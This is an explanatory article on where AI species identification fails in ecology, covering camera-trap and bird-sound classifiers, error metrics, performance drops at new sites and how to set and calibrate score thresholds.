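# Where AI species identification fails in conservation and ecological decisions

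## How AI names species, and which decisions use the names

Automated species identification uses machine-learning models to name the animals and plants in photographs and sound recordings. Ecologists apply it mainly to pictures from camera traps (unattended cameras triggered when a warm body moves in front of them), sound from recorders that run in the field for days or months, and photographs that members of the public take with their phones. Each system uses a classifier, a model that assigns a species or group name to a photograph or a stretch of sound. According to *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* (Alsini, 2026), a systematic review of camera-trap work, researchers first applied neural networks to the task in the mid-2010s, and by 2019 the models matched human volunteers on large test collections. Wildlife agencies and conservation groups now use the names in their surveys, so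 misidentifications affect the resulting maps, trends and protection measures.

### From a photograph to a name

In *Automated wildlife identification from ALA camera-trap images using SpeciesNet*, Sharma and Zhao (2026) ran 13 photographs from a survey of Queensland's Wet Tropics through SpeciesNet, a free model that Google built for camera traps. The photographs came from the Atlas of Living Australia, the national biodiversity database, which lists most of them as feral pig. Everything went well with one of the 13, which is the easiest to follow.

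The picture first goes through a detector, which draws a box around each animal, person or vehicle it finds and scores each box, but cannot tell a pig from a wallaby. In the default version of Google's *SpeciesNet*, the software then cuts out the box with the highest score, resizes it to 480 by 480 pixels and passes it to the classifier. The classifier has more than 2,000 labels. Most are species, some are broader groups such as the cat family, and a few, such as "blank" and "vehicle", are not animals. It returns the five best labels, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. For this picture, the top label was wild boar, the same species as the feral pig, with a score of 0.96.

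Fixed rules combine the two models' results into one answer. A confident detection of a person or a vehicle overrides the classifier. The rules accept a high score for "blank" if the detector has found almost nothing, and a score above 0.99 whatever the detector has found. If the user has entered a country, a location filter blocks species that do not live there. When the species score is too low, the rules move up the taxonomic tree until they reach a group with a high enough score, a step known as taxonomic rollup. If no group scores high enough, the answer is "animal" or "unknown". The boar picture kept its species name after these rules were applied.

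Seven of the other twelve did too. Another picture also had wild boar as its top label, but the score was only 0.62, so the result was "pig family". For a third picture, the top label was the large-antlered muntjac, a deer of Indochina, at 0.21, and the rollup ended at the order of hoofed mammals that includes both deer and pigs. A top label of domestic dog, at 0.44, became "mammal", a safe answer because Sharma and Zhao had searched the database only for pigs and cats. The classifier wrongly gave one picture the top label "blank", at 0.72.

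A score of 0.96 means that the model placed 96% of its total weight on that label and divided the rest among the others. It can be read as a 96% chance that the name is right only if someone has calibrated the scores by comparing them with checked answers.

### Sound clips and phone pictures

BirdNET, from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology and Chemnitz University of Technology, is the most widely used model for bird sound. *Acoustic analysis with BirdNET and (almost) no coding* (Symes, Sugai and colleagues, 2024) explains that the software cuts a recording into three-second segments and scores each one for every species on a target list. The user can limit that list to the birds likely at a given place in a given week, which rules out many absurd answers. BirdNET has no separate detector and instead reports every species that scores above a threshold, discarding the rest.

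Suppose a robin sings for three seconds while a crow calls in the distance. The robin scores 0.81, the crow scores 0.34, and the threshold is 0.5. The output is one line, for the robin. With a threshold of 0.3, the output would have two lines, since one segment can carry several names. Symes and colleagues warn against interpreting a score the same way for every bird. BirdNET may identify one species correctly at 0.25 but rarely be right about another below 0.99.

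BirdNET versions in general use up to 2025 use three-second segments, but the developer preview of version 3.0 accepts clips of any length (BirdNET, 2025). Coverage has also grown quickly. An offline phone app now recognises 8,927 of the world's roughly 11,000 bird species, according to Julius-Maximilians-Universität Würzburg's *Identify birds offline using AI*.

People help identify the species in phone pictures from the start. On iNaturalist, a platform where the public posts sightings of wild organisms, one model scores the picture by its appearance and a second, the Geomodel, predicts from the location which species are likely there. The app normally shows only look-alikes that both models support. If no similar species is expected in the area, it shows similar species from anywhere, according to iNaturalist's *What does "Expected Nearby" mean?*. The user picks a name from the list or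 types another, and other users add identifications. A record of a wild organism with a date, a location and a photograph or sound can reach Research Grade, the platform's mark of a settled record, once more than two-thirds of the identifiers agree on the species, according to iNaturalist's *What is the Data Quality Assessment and how do observations qualify*.

According to iNaturalist's *Which taxa are included in the computer vision suggestions?*, a species must have at least 100 photographs from at least 60 sightings before the model can include it. For species below either threshold, the model can suggest a genus or family at best.

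### Counting the errors

In a hypothetical example, camera traps take 10,000 images over a season, and 200 of them show a fox. A model correctly labels 160 of those 200 and wrongly labels 20 other images as fox.

| | Model reports a fox | Model reports no fox | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox in the image | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| No fox in the image | 20 | 9,780 | 9,800 |
| Total | 180 | 9,820 | 10,000 |

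The 20 reports of a fox that was not there are false positives, and the 40 foxes that the model did not report are false negatives. Recall is the share of real foxes that the model reports, 160 out of 200, or 80%. Precision is the share of fox reports that are correct, 160 out of 180, or 89%.

Plain accuracy, the share of all 10,000 images that the model gets right, is 99.4%, but a model that never reported a fox would still score 98%. Ammar, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and decision support in applied ecology*, recommend precision and recall because together they show how a system trades one error against the other. Raising the threshold removes some of the 20 wrong reports but also some of the 160 right ones, so precision usually rises as recall falls.

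Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how often a species actually occurs in the images. In the table, the base rate for foxes is 2%. In a valley where only 20 of 10,000 images show a fox, the same model would find 16 of them at the same recall. It would still mislabel about 20 other images as foxes, because there are as many badgers and cats as before, so its precision would drop to 16 out of 36, or 44%. Many species of conservation interest are at least this scarce. Alsini cites a field study in which cameras ran for a combined 291 nights and took four photographs of the armadillo the researchers were looking for.

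The valley example assumed that the new pictures resemble the old ones, but often they do not. This difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift. iNaturalist's *Why can't computer vision identify my photo correctly?* gives an example. The platform's model learns each species mostly from phone pictures of living organisms outdoors, so it will probably do badly on a pinned insect of the same species in a museum drawer. A change of camera, season or vegetation can have a similar effect.

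Every number in the table depends on knowing which images really show a fox. This knowledge is called ground truth, a term that overstates its certainty, since it is usually an expert's opinion of the same image or sound. *Deep learning‐based ecological analysis of camera trap images*, for instance, used 82,300 labelled images from an African savannah and 40,308 from an Asian dry forest, with experts' identifications as the standard. On iNaturalist, the standard is the users' collective vote. A specimen or DNA sample from the animal in the picture is rarely available.

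The expert who labels the test data has only the same blurred flank or faint call to go on as the model. If both mistake a young jackal for a fox, the error counts as a success, and if only the expert is wrong, the model's correct answer counts as an error. A recall of 80% therefore measures agreement with the person who did the labelling, as does Google's own figure that 94.5% of SpeciesNet's species-level names are correct. The difference between agreement and accuracy hardly matters for a zebra in daylight, but it matters a good deal for small brown birds or for bats that experts struggle to tell apart.

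### What the names are for

The British Bat Survey is a fairly typical user of AI identification. Volunteers put out recorders, a classifier picks out the bat calls, and experts check the results, especially for rare and difficult species. According to Ammar and colleagues, the survey sets its thresholds to favour recall and relies on the experts to remove false positives. The names are then used in national population trends, biodiversity indicators and assessments of conservation status, but the survey does not use them for enforcement. In other uses, a name can lead much more directly to an irreversible act, and the relative importance of false positives and false negatives varies by use.

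False positives do the most damage to range maps. These maps are built from places where somebody has recorded the species, so one wrong record far from the others can add a whole district. A missed animal in a well-studied area makes little difference because other records fill the gap. By April 2025, iNaturalist had released open range maps for 100,000 modelled species and groups.

A population trend can tolerate a steady error because it measures change from year to year. If recall stays at 80%, the index is too low by the same proportion every year. If recall drops from 80% to 60% because somebody replaced the cameras, the number of fox images found falls by a quarter even if the fox population hasn't changed. The main danger is therefore a changing false negative rate for common species, and false positives for species that are disappearing. If all the foxes in the table died out, the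 model would still produce about 20 false fox detections a season, and the graph would level off above zero.

A development permit can depend on whether a protected animal lives on the site. A false negative does the most harm here, because the habitat may be gone before anyone looks again. A false positive delays the developer and costs them money, but an ecologist can go back to the recording and correct it. Emergency protection, such as a halt to logging around a den, is also vulnerable to false negatives, because it begins only after a report. False positives do more harm than in a permit survey, though, because work stops before anyone checks the report.

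When invasive animals are being killed, by contrast, false positives are usually more serious than misses. Feral cats and pigs are both invasive in Australia. A device set to poison cats will poison any animal it identifies as a cat, so a false positive can kill a native animal, and no later review can undo that. A cat that the device misses may well come past again the next night. Misses become as serious only towards the end of an eradication, when one surviving pair can restore the population.

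No single setting can serve all these uses, yet software comes with one already chosen. Google designed SpeciesNet's rules mainly to save time for people who review images, and treats missing an animal as potentially worse than misnaming one. That preference is sensible for sorting pictures but wrong for a device that kills animals. Ammar and colleagues advise that the people who will act on the results should help set the acceptable error rates before the system runs.

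### Why people do not check everything

Some projects still have a person look at every file. Of the 637 publications Alsini's search found, the review excluded 82 because they used camera traps without any automated identification. But checking every file by hand becomes impractical at a fairly modest scale. A usable camera costs about 200 to 800 dollars, according to *Addressing significant challenges for animal detection in camera trap images*, and needs only occasional visits, but someone has to look at every picture it takes. Moving vegetation also triggers cameras, so people spend much of that time on empty pictures. *To crop or not to crop* (Ahumada, Beery and colleagues, 2024) notes that a single survey can produce millions of images.

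Snapshot Serengeti, a camera-trap project that has run in Tanzania since 2010, recruited online volunteers to label its images, but they couldn't keep up. Birch and Morris (2026), in *How our open-source AI model SpeciesNet is helping to promote wildlife conservation*, report a backlog of 11 million images. One person spending five seconds on each image and working 1,800 hours a year would need eight and a half years to label them all. The AI model SpeciesNet took days. An ordinary laptop running SpeciesNet can process about 30,000 images a day, according to Birch and Morris (2026), in *Where wild things roam*.

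Sound is even harder to label by hand, because nobody can take in an hour of recording at a glance. One recorder running around the clock fills 28,800 three-second segments a day. A hundred of them running for a month produce 72,000 hours of audio, which would take one person 40 years of full-time listening. The decision that the survey was meant to inform would be long past by then. The labels would also be inconsistent, because people disagree about animals that are hard to identify, and the same person may name them differently on different days.

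Most large projects combine AI identification with human review. Beery, who has built such models for a decade, reports in *AI & Ecology* (2026) that they cut processing from years to days, and argues for placing human checks where they catch the most errors instead of aiming for full autonomy. Idaho's state wildlife agency uses SpeciesNet to sort millions of images a year by species before its experts make the final review. Sorting makes mistakes easier to spot, such as a fox in a folder of deer.

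Reviewers save work by opening only the images in which the model reports the species they want, but they don't find the animals it missed. In the fox example, they would open 180 images and find all 20 false positives, but the 40 missed foxes would remain among the 9,820 images they didn't open.

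## Testing an image classifier before using it at a new site

Before running a classifier on a new set of cameras, users usually have only the accuracy its developers published, which was measured on the developers' own test pictures. At the new site the model may do nearly as well or may miss most of the animals, and the published figure is little help in predicting which. Finding out requires labelling some local pictures and comparing the model's identifications with those labels.

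### Why accuracy falls at a new camera

A camera trap stays strapped to the same tree for months, so all its pictures show the same rocks and bushes. If one camera took most of the coyote pictures in the training data, the bushes in them predict the label about as well as the coyotes do, and the model learns to use both. Another camera has different bushes in view, so what the model learned about the first camera's bushes is useless or misleading there. The type of flash, the height of the camera and the direction of the light can mislead the model in the same way.

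Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest to measure how much worse a classifier performs at new sites. They trained it on pictures that ten of the cameras took on even-numbered days, then tested it on the same cameras' pictures from odd-numbered days and on pictures from nine other cameras. The error rate was 19% at the familiar cameras and 41% at the new ones. All the cameras were in one region, and the overall mix of species in the two test sets was similar, so the change of scene probably caused most of the difference.

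Cropping each picture to the animal, as SpeciesNet does, removes much of the background. This greatly reduced the error rate, to 8% at familiar cameras and 20% at new ones, but the rate was still more than twice as high at new cameras. A cropped picture still includes the light, the angle and a margin of vegetation.

The mix of species matters too, and it can change a model's overall accuracy even if the model performs identically on every species. In this invented example, one classifier runs at two sites:

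| | Share named correctly | Images at site A | Correct at A | Images at site B | Correct at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roe deer | 98% | 900 | 882 | 300 | 294 |
| Red fox | 75% | 80 | 60 | 400 | 300 |
| Pine marten | 10% | 20 | 2 | 300 | 30 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 944 | 1,000 | 624 |

Accuracy is 94.4% at site A and 62.4% at site B, although the model recognises each species at the same rate at both sites. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to performance on rare species. The model identified only 2 of the 20 pine martens at site A, but accuracy there would have been 94.2% if it had missed them all and 96.2% if it had found them all. Balanced accuracy, the average of the three species' rates, is 61% at both sites and is a much better warning of such failures.

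A new site may also have animals for which the model has no label. Birch and Morris report that the Wildlife Observatory of Australia had to retrain SpeciesNet to recognise the musky rat-kangaroo and the orange-footed scrubfowl because neither was among its 2,498 categories. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) attributed the worst drops in performance in new regions to the combination of unfamiliar species and changed backgrounds.

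Larger training sets helped, but unevenly. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (Fergus, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model Tabak's group trained on American images was 81.8% accurate when the group tested it in 2019 on Canadian images of the same species. The group trained its next model on almost three million images from 18 studies in ten US states. *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms* (Tabak, Norouzzadeh and colleagues, 2020) reports that this model correctly identified 96.8% of images in a random tenth of that collection. Users at any new site would have seen that same figure beforehand, but accuracy varied widely when the group tested the model on four collections from elsewhere. It was 91% for images from Saskatchewan, 56% for the American Southwest, 51% for another US collection and 36% for Missouri.

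Norman and colleagues (2022) found a mean F1 of 0.32 at new camera locations in tropical forest. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so it is low if either is low. For example, a model with perfect precision and 20% recall has an F1 of only 0.33.

### Recent models at new sites

Google tested SpeciesNet on whole camera-trap projects that it had kept out of training, which is a stricter test than setting aside random images. Birch and Morris report that the system found 99.4% of the images containing animals. It gave a species name 83% of the time, and 94.5% of those names were correct. So about 78% of animals got the right species name, about 5% got a wrong one, and the remaining 17% got a broader name or none.

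These are averages over a set of projects, and they don't show how far a single project can fall below them. SpeciesNet seems to do poorly in Kibale National Park in Uganda. On videos from the park, DeepForestVision, a free model for African tropical forests, outperformed SpeciesNet in accuracy by 37.7%, according to Magaldi, d'Audiffret and colleagues (2027), in *DeepForestVisionV2*. The comparison was independent of Google, but DeepForestVision's own developers ran it. They also had to add software that let SpeciesNet process video, because it works only on photographs.

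The accuracy of DeepForestVision's successor varies considerably within one park, Kibale. Magaldi and colleagues measured 89% on 17,899 videos from the forest interior but 72% on 1,016 videos from riverbanks, where the cameras had open views and filmed water birds, hippopotamuses and otters, which rarely appear under a closed canopy. Kibale should be an easy test for this model, because the chimpanzee project that recorded the test videos also supplied about two-thirds of the training videos. Even in the forest interior, balanced accuracy was only 77%, so the 89% depends heavily on the common animals.

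At the edge of the park, where cameras are used to detect primates raiding crops, the original model classified 62% of the 146 test videos correctly. Most of its errors came from having no label for goats, which appeared in 50 of the videos and limited its accuracy to 66% at most. A new version with labels for goats and other domestic animals reached 86%, and false alarms about primates fell from 11 to none, but it missed five real intrusions, compared with three for the original.

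A model can also perform poorly when tested on animals from its home country. In *Optimizing the Accuracy and Efficiency of Camera Trap Image Analysis*, Hitchcock, Tollington and colleagues (2026) used pictures from gardens around Chester, where volunteers had put out cameras to look for hedgehogs. They ran 234 records from 170 surveys through the UK Mammals model of Conservation AI, a platform from Liverpool John Moores University, and judged the results against two wildlife researchers' labels.

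At a threshold of 0.65, the lowest in the study, every image that the model labelled as a hedgehog showed one. But it found only 20% of the 177 hedgehogs, compared with 61% of the foxes. A survey based on these labels would have recorded many gardens with hedgehogs as having none. Retraining on 2,341 more labelled images raised hedgehog recall to only 44%.

Hitchcock and colleagues suggest that the model did poorly on hedgehogs because garden furniture and long grass hide a small, round animal, and because the training pictures included few gardens. They did not test either explanation. The figures for badgers are weak because there were only eight badgers, so a rise in recall from 75% to 88% means the model correctly identified one more. One of the researchers belongs to the team that built the model, which if anything makes the poor result for hedgehogs more believable.

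The same team has since released a new UK model, with a precision of 0.988 and a recall of 0.965. Fergus and colleagues measured these on pictures from the same sites and cameras as the training data, and say they leave new sites to future work. The 0.965 therefore doesn't show that the new model solves the problem with the Chester hedgehogs. It may well be better, but somebody has to test it on garden pictures first.

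A fixed camera can also become, in effect, a new site as leaves fall, snow covers the ground and some animals migrate. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, using STREAMTRAP, a benchmark they built from 546 cameras with at least six months of pictures each. They first tested BioCLIP 2, a general biological model that can name more than 800,000 species, with a list of the species known at each camera but no local training. Balanced accuracy was above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at another 162. Accuracy might be lower in a real project, because the benchmark keeps only pictures with a single species and a confidently detected animal.

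They then simulated a project that labels its pictures as they come in. At each step they trained the model on all the pictures the camera had taken so far and tested it on the next interval, usually about a month. At 20 cameras for which they list separate results, ordinary retraining lowered accuracy every time, from an average of 75.8% to 53.2%. At one camera it fell from 66% to 11%. A month's pictures from one camera may include hundreds of one species and a handful of another, and the next month's animals and vegetation may be different.

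A more careful method, which adjusts only a small part of the model and gives scarce species extra weight in training, raised the average at those cameras to 82.2%. Users can't assume that retraining on local data has improved a model until someone has tested it on later pictures.

### The Amazonian fish classifier

The widest gap between a classifier's published accuracy and its accuracy in a later test comes from fish photographs. Robillard, Trizna and colleagues (2023), in *Application of a deep learning image classifier for identification of Amazonian fishes*, wanted to let fishermen and local communities identify their catch without a specialist. The Amazon basin has more than 2,700 species of freshwater fish, and few people can tell them apart.

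Researchers photographed fish from the upper Morona River in Peru and added pictures of museum specimens, for a total of 3,068 images. To keep the background from influencing the result, they trained one model to find the fish and black out everything else. They trained a second model to sort the fish into 33 genera, randomly splitting the usable images into 2,387 for training and 596 for testing. The classifier identified the correct genus in 584 of the test images, or 97.99%. The researchers put it online as a free application.

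In *Well-intentioned initiatives hinder understanding biodiversity conservation* (2024), Campos, de Oliveira and colleagues tested the application on 100 other photographs. Most came from rivers in northern and northeastern Brazil, and the rest from the Beni and Mamoré rivers. The fish belonged to 21 genera, all of which the model had been trained on. It identified 18 correctly. In 54 of the 82 mistakes, it put the fish in the wrong taxonomic order, comparable to mistaking a catfish for a tetra. Its probabilities were about as high for wrong names as for right ones, so a user could not have relied on them to spot the mistakes.

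They also uploaded a plain black rectangle. The first model correctly found no fish in it, but the application still gave the tiny tetra *Tyttocharax* as the most likely genus, at 39%. The classifier had probably learned to associate almost entirely black pictures with *Tyttocharax*, because its training pictures were on average 94% black after the blacking-out step, and those of *Tyttocharax* were 99.7% black.

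The 97.99% result looked more general than it was, for two reasons. The test pictures came from the same rivers, collections and photographers as the training pictures. Robillard and colleagues also photographed museum specimens from several angles before splitting the images at random, so pictures of one fish could end up in both the training and test sets. Near the end of the paper, they warned that nobody had explored the model's use outside the northwestern Amazon, but that does not help a fisherman using the application on a phone in Maranhão.

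The retest used only 100 photographs. The rivers, cameras, backgrounds and probably many of the species all changed at once, so it cannot show which change caused the poor results. The classifier identified 18 of the 100 pictures correctly, while random guessing among 33 genera would get about three right, so Campos and colleagues are too harsh in concluding that it did no better than chance. Eighteen is still far too few for any conservation use, and they recommend keeping the tool to large commercial fish or to cases where little depends on the identification. Robillard and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

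### Is there a transferability crisis?

*Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026) argues that cases like this result from how researchers evaluate models. A test result carries over to new pictures only if they vary in the same ways as the test pictures, and in similar proportions. But an animal can stand at any distance and angle, against any background, among any other species, and no collection of pictures can cover every combination. The paper therefore calls published accuracies "severely misleading unless applied within highly constrained scenarios".

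Their main example from camera traps is the model by Tabak and colleagues, whose accuracy fell from about 97% to as low as 36%. They do not mention that the same model scored 91% in Saskatchewan. Other models have also done well at new sites. Fergus and colleagues report that a model for Gabon by Whytock and colleagues reached 90% at 227 new camera stations. Tabak and colleagues also built a model that only separates empty pictures from pictures with an animal. It was trained in the United States and was 91% to 94% accurate in South Africa, Tanzania and New Zealand. BioCLIP 2 did well at 161 of the STREAMTRAP cameras with no local training.

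No test set can cover the endless combinations of animal and scenery, but accuracy doesn't necessarily drop sharply on pictures unlike those in the test set. A zebra has stripes against any background, so a model that relies on the stripes can identify one in a place missing from its training pictures. How much a given model relies on the animal rather than the scenery has to be measured, and results range from excellent to useless. Broader training seems to help, since Tabak and colleagues found that accuracy on outside pictures rose as they added more studies to the training data.

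Murray adds, in the University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren’t as smart as we think*, that a model can work badly and still seem very confident, as the fish classifier did. In the Ugandan test, however, DeepForestVisionV2 was right more often than its scores implied. Overconfidence at a new site is therefore common enough to worry about, but users cannot assume it and simply lower the scores.

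The essay's practical advice is its strongest part. Models sometimes work well at new sites, but nobody can yet reliably predict where. Jeon and colleagues list predicting a model's success at a new camera among their open questions. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray ask developers to publish their test images and the conditions under which the accuracy should hold. They also want more developers to offer web pages where users can test a model on pictures they have labelled themselves. The fish classifier had such a page, and 100 photographs were enough to expose the problem.

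### Running a local test

A useful test begins with a sample of pictures from the cameras the project will use. The sample should cover every habitat type and more than one season, and it must include pictures that the model labels as empty. In the Chester gardens, most of the missed hedgehogs were in pictures labelled as empty.

Rare species are hard to test because a random sample contains few images of them. If 2% of images show a fox, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20 fox images, and a rarer animal may not appear at all. Adding images that the model has labelled as the rare species helps to estimate precision but not recall. To estimate recall, the project needs images of the species that people found without the model, such as those from an older survey sorted entirely by hand.

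The people labelling the sample should not see the model's answers, because a name on the screen makes a blurred animal look like that species. Labelling need not take long. Hitchcock and colleagues timed their human observers at 3.2 seconds an image, so 1,000 images would take just under an hour. Images from a tropical forest with dozens of similar species would take much longer.

Anyone who plans to retrain the model has to divide the labelled pictures by camera, using some cameras for training and others only for testing. Splitting the pictures at random overstates the model's accuracy, because many cameras take three frames each time something triggers them. If someone sets aside a random 10% of those frames for testing, there is a 99% chance that at least one of a test frame's two companions is in the training data. The model is then tested on near copies of its training pictures, with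 the animal in almost the same pose.

If a model is used without further training, its training data normally include no images from the local cameras, so there is no need to split the cameras into training and test sets. SpeciesNet can be an exception. Birch and Morris explain that images users have labelled and checked on Wildlife Insights, the platform that hosts SpeciesNet, can become training data for later versions. A project that has stored its images there may therefore test the model on images used to train it.

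Testing a classifier on cameras that were not used in training can still overestimate how well it will do at a new site. Magaldi and colleagues divided their training and validation data by camera and got 86% on the validation pictures but 72% on the riverbanks. A test on new cameras in the same forest supports using the classifier in that forest. A project that will expand to another valley should keep one valley's pictures out of training and test on them, and a project that will run for years should do the same with its latest months.

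The results should go in a table with a row for each species and separate columns for day and night. The table should give counts as well as percentages, so that readers can see when a percentage is based on only eight badgers. Night pictures are usually black and white, and often blurred. A model that finds 90% of foxes by day and 50% at night would make foxes look more active by day than they are. This bias matters to projects such as Red Otus, a Colombian network of 446 cameras, whose analysts are studying whether mammals are becoming more nocturnal.

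It also helps to record whether the software missed an animal or misidentified it. If one model detects animals and another identifies them, lowering the detector's threshold might help it catch a hedgehog it missed, but further training of the second model won't.

If the problem is wrong species names, local retraining is worth trying, mainly where the first test went badly. Among the 20 STREAMTRAP cameras with separate results, even the careful retraining method made results worse at four of the eight cameras that started above 80%, but at only one of the twelve that started below. The retrained model needs its own test, on cameras and months that it did not train on, and the project should keep the old version in case the new one does worse.

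The classifier will still fail on some species. For those, Hitchcock and colleagues propose running two models in sequence. MegaDetector, a widely used free detector, runs first with a low confidence threshold so that it discards few real animals. The species model runs next with a high threshold, and identifications above that threshold are accepted. People then review every picture for which either model had low confidence, and every picture that the species model labeled blank.

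## Setting score thresholds for sound recordings

A recorder left in a forest for a season can produce millions of detections, so most projects use a threshold to decide which to keep. The right threshold depends on the species, the place and the purpose, and finding it requires listening to a sample of the clips.

### How the models score a clip

BirdNET and Perch, a similar model from Google, turn a short clip into a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time on one axis and pitch on the other. A neural network then analyses the spectrogram much as an image classifier analyses a photograph. Perch uses five-second clips, while BirdNET 2.4, the version in general use, uses three-second clips. The species scores for one clip do not have to add up to 1, because several birds may be singing at once.

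*Perch 2.0* (2025) reports the best results to date on BirdSET and BEANS, two standard collections of test sounds. *Perch 2.0 transfers 'whale' to underwater tasks* (Burns, Harrell and colleagues, 2025) says the model learned from recordings of 14,597 species, including mammals, amphibians and insects. Users can train a small classifier on top of it from a few labelled examples. Burns and colleagues found that this generally worked better with Perch 2.0 than with its competitors, even for whales, which are almost absent from its training data. Perch is therefore a good starting point for a custom classifier, but users can't work out from benchmark results which threshold to use for a thrush in a particular wood.

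The preview of BirdNET 3.0 has a much larger training set and a different architecture, according to BirdNET. No independent field tests of it seem to have appeared yet, and the studies below used version 2.4 or older. A score of 0.8 may not mean the same in the new version as in the old one, so users who upgrade will have to set their thresholds again.

### What makes sound hard

Birds often sing at the same time, especially at dawn, and their songs overlap in the spectrogram. A distant song loses its high notes first, and echoes from the trees blur it. Wind, rain, insects and traffic mask parts of what is left. Some birds imitate others. If a starling whistles like a curlew, a model can match the sound well and still produce a false positive for curlew. Many songbirds also have regional dialects, so a model that learned a species mainly from recordings made in one country may do worse in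 another.

The training recordings cause a further problem. Most come from public sound libraries, whose contributors usually point a microphone at one nearby bird. An unattended recorder picks up everything within earshot, mostly from farther away. *Studying domain shifts in bioacoustic recording style between focal and soundscape recordings* (Perry, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines this difference, a form of distribution shift. It affects nearly everyone who uses these models on recordings from unattended recorders, even where the model has learned every local species. The library labels can also leave out background birds. If a wren sings in the background of a recording labelled "blackbird", the model may learn to associate wren song with blackbirds.

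### BirdNET on six continents

*A global assessment of BirdNET performance* (Funosas, Sebastián-González and colleagues, 2026) reports the first worldwide test of BirdNET. The test compared BirdNET 2.4's output on 4,224 one-minute recordings from 67 sites with the labels of local ornithologists. *WABAD* (2026) describes the public collection the recordings come from, which contains 91,931 labelled vocalisations of 1,192 species. The ornithologists could replay a recording as often as they liked, and drew a box around each vocalisation on the spectrogram to mark its start, end and pitch.

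One person labelled the recordings from each site. Pérez-Granados, Funosas and colleagues report in *Optimization of passive acoustic bird surveys* that the collection's coordinators double-checked about 30% of the files, but no second expert labelled the same recordings independently. The test therefore cannot show how often two experts would have disagreed.

The table gives the results at BirdNET's default threshold of 0.1. The first two percentages refer to single vocalisations. The third is the share of the species BirdNET listed for a site that were correct.

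| | Sites | Precision | Recall | Precision of species lists | Adjusted PR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 4 | 57% | 24% | 27% | 0.04 |
| Asia | 3 | 68% | 26% | 27% | 0.03 |
| Central and South America | 20 | 71% | 46% | 34% | 0.13 |
| Europe | 27 | 61% | 51% | 28% | 0.16 |
| North America | 9 | 65% | 52% | 37% | 0.23 |
| Oceania | 4 | 69% | 45% | 62% | 0.20 |

Recall varied much more than precision. BirdNET missed about three-quarters of the vocalisations in Africa and Asia. Missing labels explain only part of this low recall. BirdNET had no label for 16% of the African species and 5% of the Asian ones, but it also lacked labels for 28% of the species in Oceania, where recall was much better.

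Funosas and colleagues think the main cause is a shortage of training recordings from Africa and Asia. Oceania's results fit that explanation, since half of its data came from Hawaii, and a Hawaiian project had given BirdNET's developers many labelled recordings. Hawaii also has few bird species, which makes identification easier. The study had only three sites in Asia and four in Africa, so its figures for whole continents are rough, and their confidence intervals partly overlap.

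The values of 0.03 and 0.04 in the last column are precision-recall AUCs (areas under the curve) for single vocalisations, adjusted for the range of recall. They do not mean that only 3% or 4% of the identifications were correct. Funosas and colleagues plotted precision against recall at 90 thresholds from 0.10 to 0.99 and measured the area under the line. A model that finds few calls at any threshold has a short line, and therefore a small area, even if it is precise.

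The paper describes the adjustment as dividing the area by the range of recall that the line covers. That should give roughly the average precision along the line. But this average could hardly be 0.03 in Asia, where precision was 68% even at the lowest threshold. The values are safer to use for ranking the continents than as absolute measures.

Species lists had low precision almost everywhere because a single wrong detection is enough to add a species. In an extreme case, the one desert site, experts identified 13 species and BirdNET found 11 of them, but the precision of its list was 14%. The list must have had about 77 species, about 66 of them wrong.

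Wetlands had the lowest precision of any habitat for single vocalisations, at 55%. Funosas and colleagues suggest that many waterfowl court by display rather than song, so their calls are less distinctive. However, the effects of habitat and continent are hard to separate in these data because some habitats occur on only one or two continents.

### Why one threshold cannot serve all species

Funosas and colleagues found that raising the score threshold from 0.1 to 0.75 removed nearly all false positives for the chestnut-capped brushfinch of Latin America while keeping most of its correct detections, but removed at least 90% of correct detections for the great reed warbler. A survey that used 0.75 for both species would make the warbler look far scarcer than it is.

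Precision for the same species can also vary between studies. For the common raven, Funosas and colleagues cite 94%, 66% and, in a 2022 study by Cole and colleagues, 29%.

Some birds go undetected at every threshold. The rufous-faced warbler was common in the Asian recordings, but BirdNET never detected it. BirdNET's location filter, which relies on sightings birdwatchers submit to the eBird database, had left the species off most of the local lists. Where few birdwatchers submit sightings, users should check the local species list by hand before running the model.

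Pérez-Granados and colleagues used the same recordings to look for the best general settings. If precision and recall matter equally, they recommend a threshold of 0.1 to 0.3 for finding individual vocalisations and about 0.5 for listing the species at a site. The threshold can be higher for a species list because a bird may sing many times, and only one song has to be clear enough to pass.

The best threshold depends on how much false identifications matter relative to missed species. When Funosas and colleagues gave precision much more weight than recall, the best threshold for species lists rose to about 0.9, and it fell to 0.1, the lowest they tried, when they gave recall much more weight. In an earlier European test led by Funosas, no threshold gave both good precision and good recall, and F1 stayed below 0.5 throughout.

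Overlap and sensitivity settings also affect the scores. By default, BirdNET cuts a recording into clips that do not overlap, so a cut can fall in the middle of a song. With an overlap of two seconds, a new clip starts every second and most short songs fit whole into at least one. This overlap worked best for finding single vocalisations at 64 of the 67 sites, but it triples the number of clips to process. Sensitivity spreads the scores out or pushes them towards the extremes, so a threshold from another study can't be interpreted without knowing the sensitivity and model version used.

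### Turning a score into a probability

Calibration replaces these general recommendations with a threshold for one species in one set of recordings. In the method Symes and colleagues explain, the user exports clips that BirdNET has labelled as the species, with scores from low to high. An expert marks each clip 1 if the species is audible and 0 if it is not or if the clip is doubtful. The expert has to know the alarm and contact calls as well as the song, or correct detections will count as errors.

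A statistics program then fits a logistic curve to the marks. The curve gives the probability P that a detection with score s is correct:

logit(P) = ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × s

The number b describes how quickly the probability rises with the score, and a sets its starting level. To find the threshold for a chosen probability, the user solves for s:

s = (logit(P) − a) / b

Suppose a is −4 and b is 8 for species A. For a probability of 95%, logit(P) is ln(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.94, so the threshold is (2.94 + 4) / 8 = 0.87. For species B, b is also 8 but a is −6. The same calculation gives (2.94 + 6) / 8 = 1.12, which is above the highest possible score, so no detection of species B can reach 95% on its score alone.

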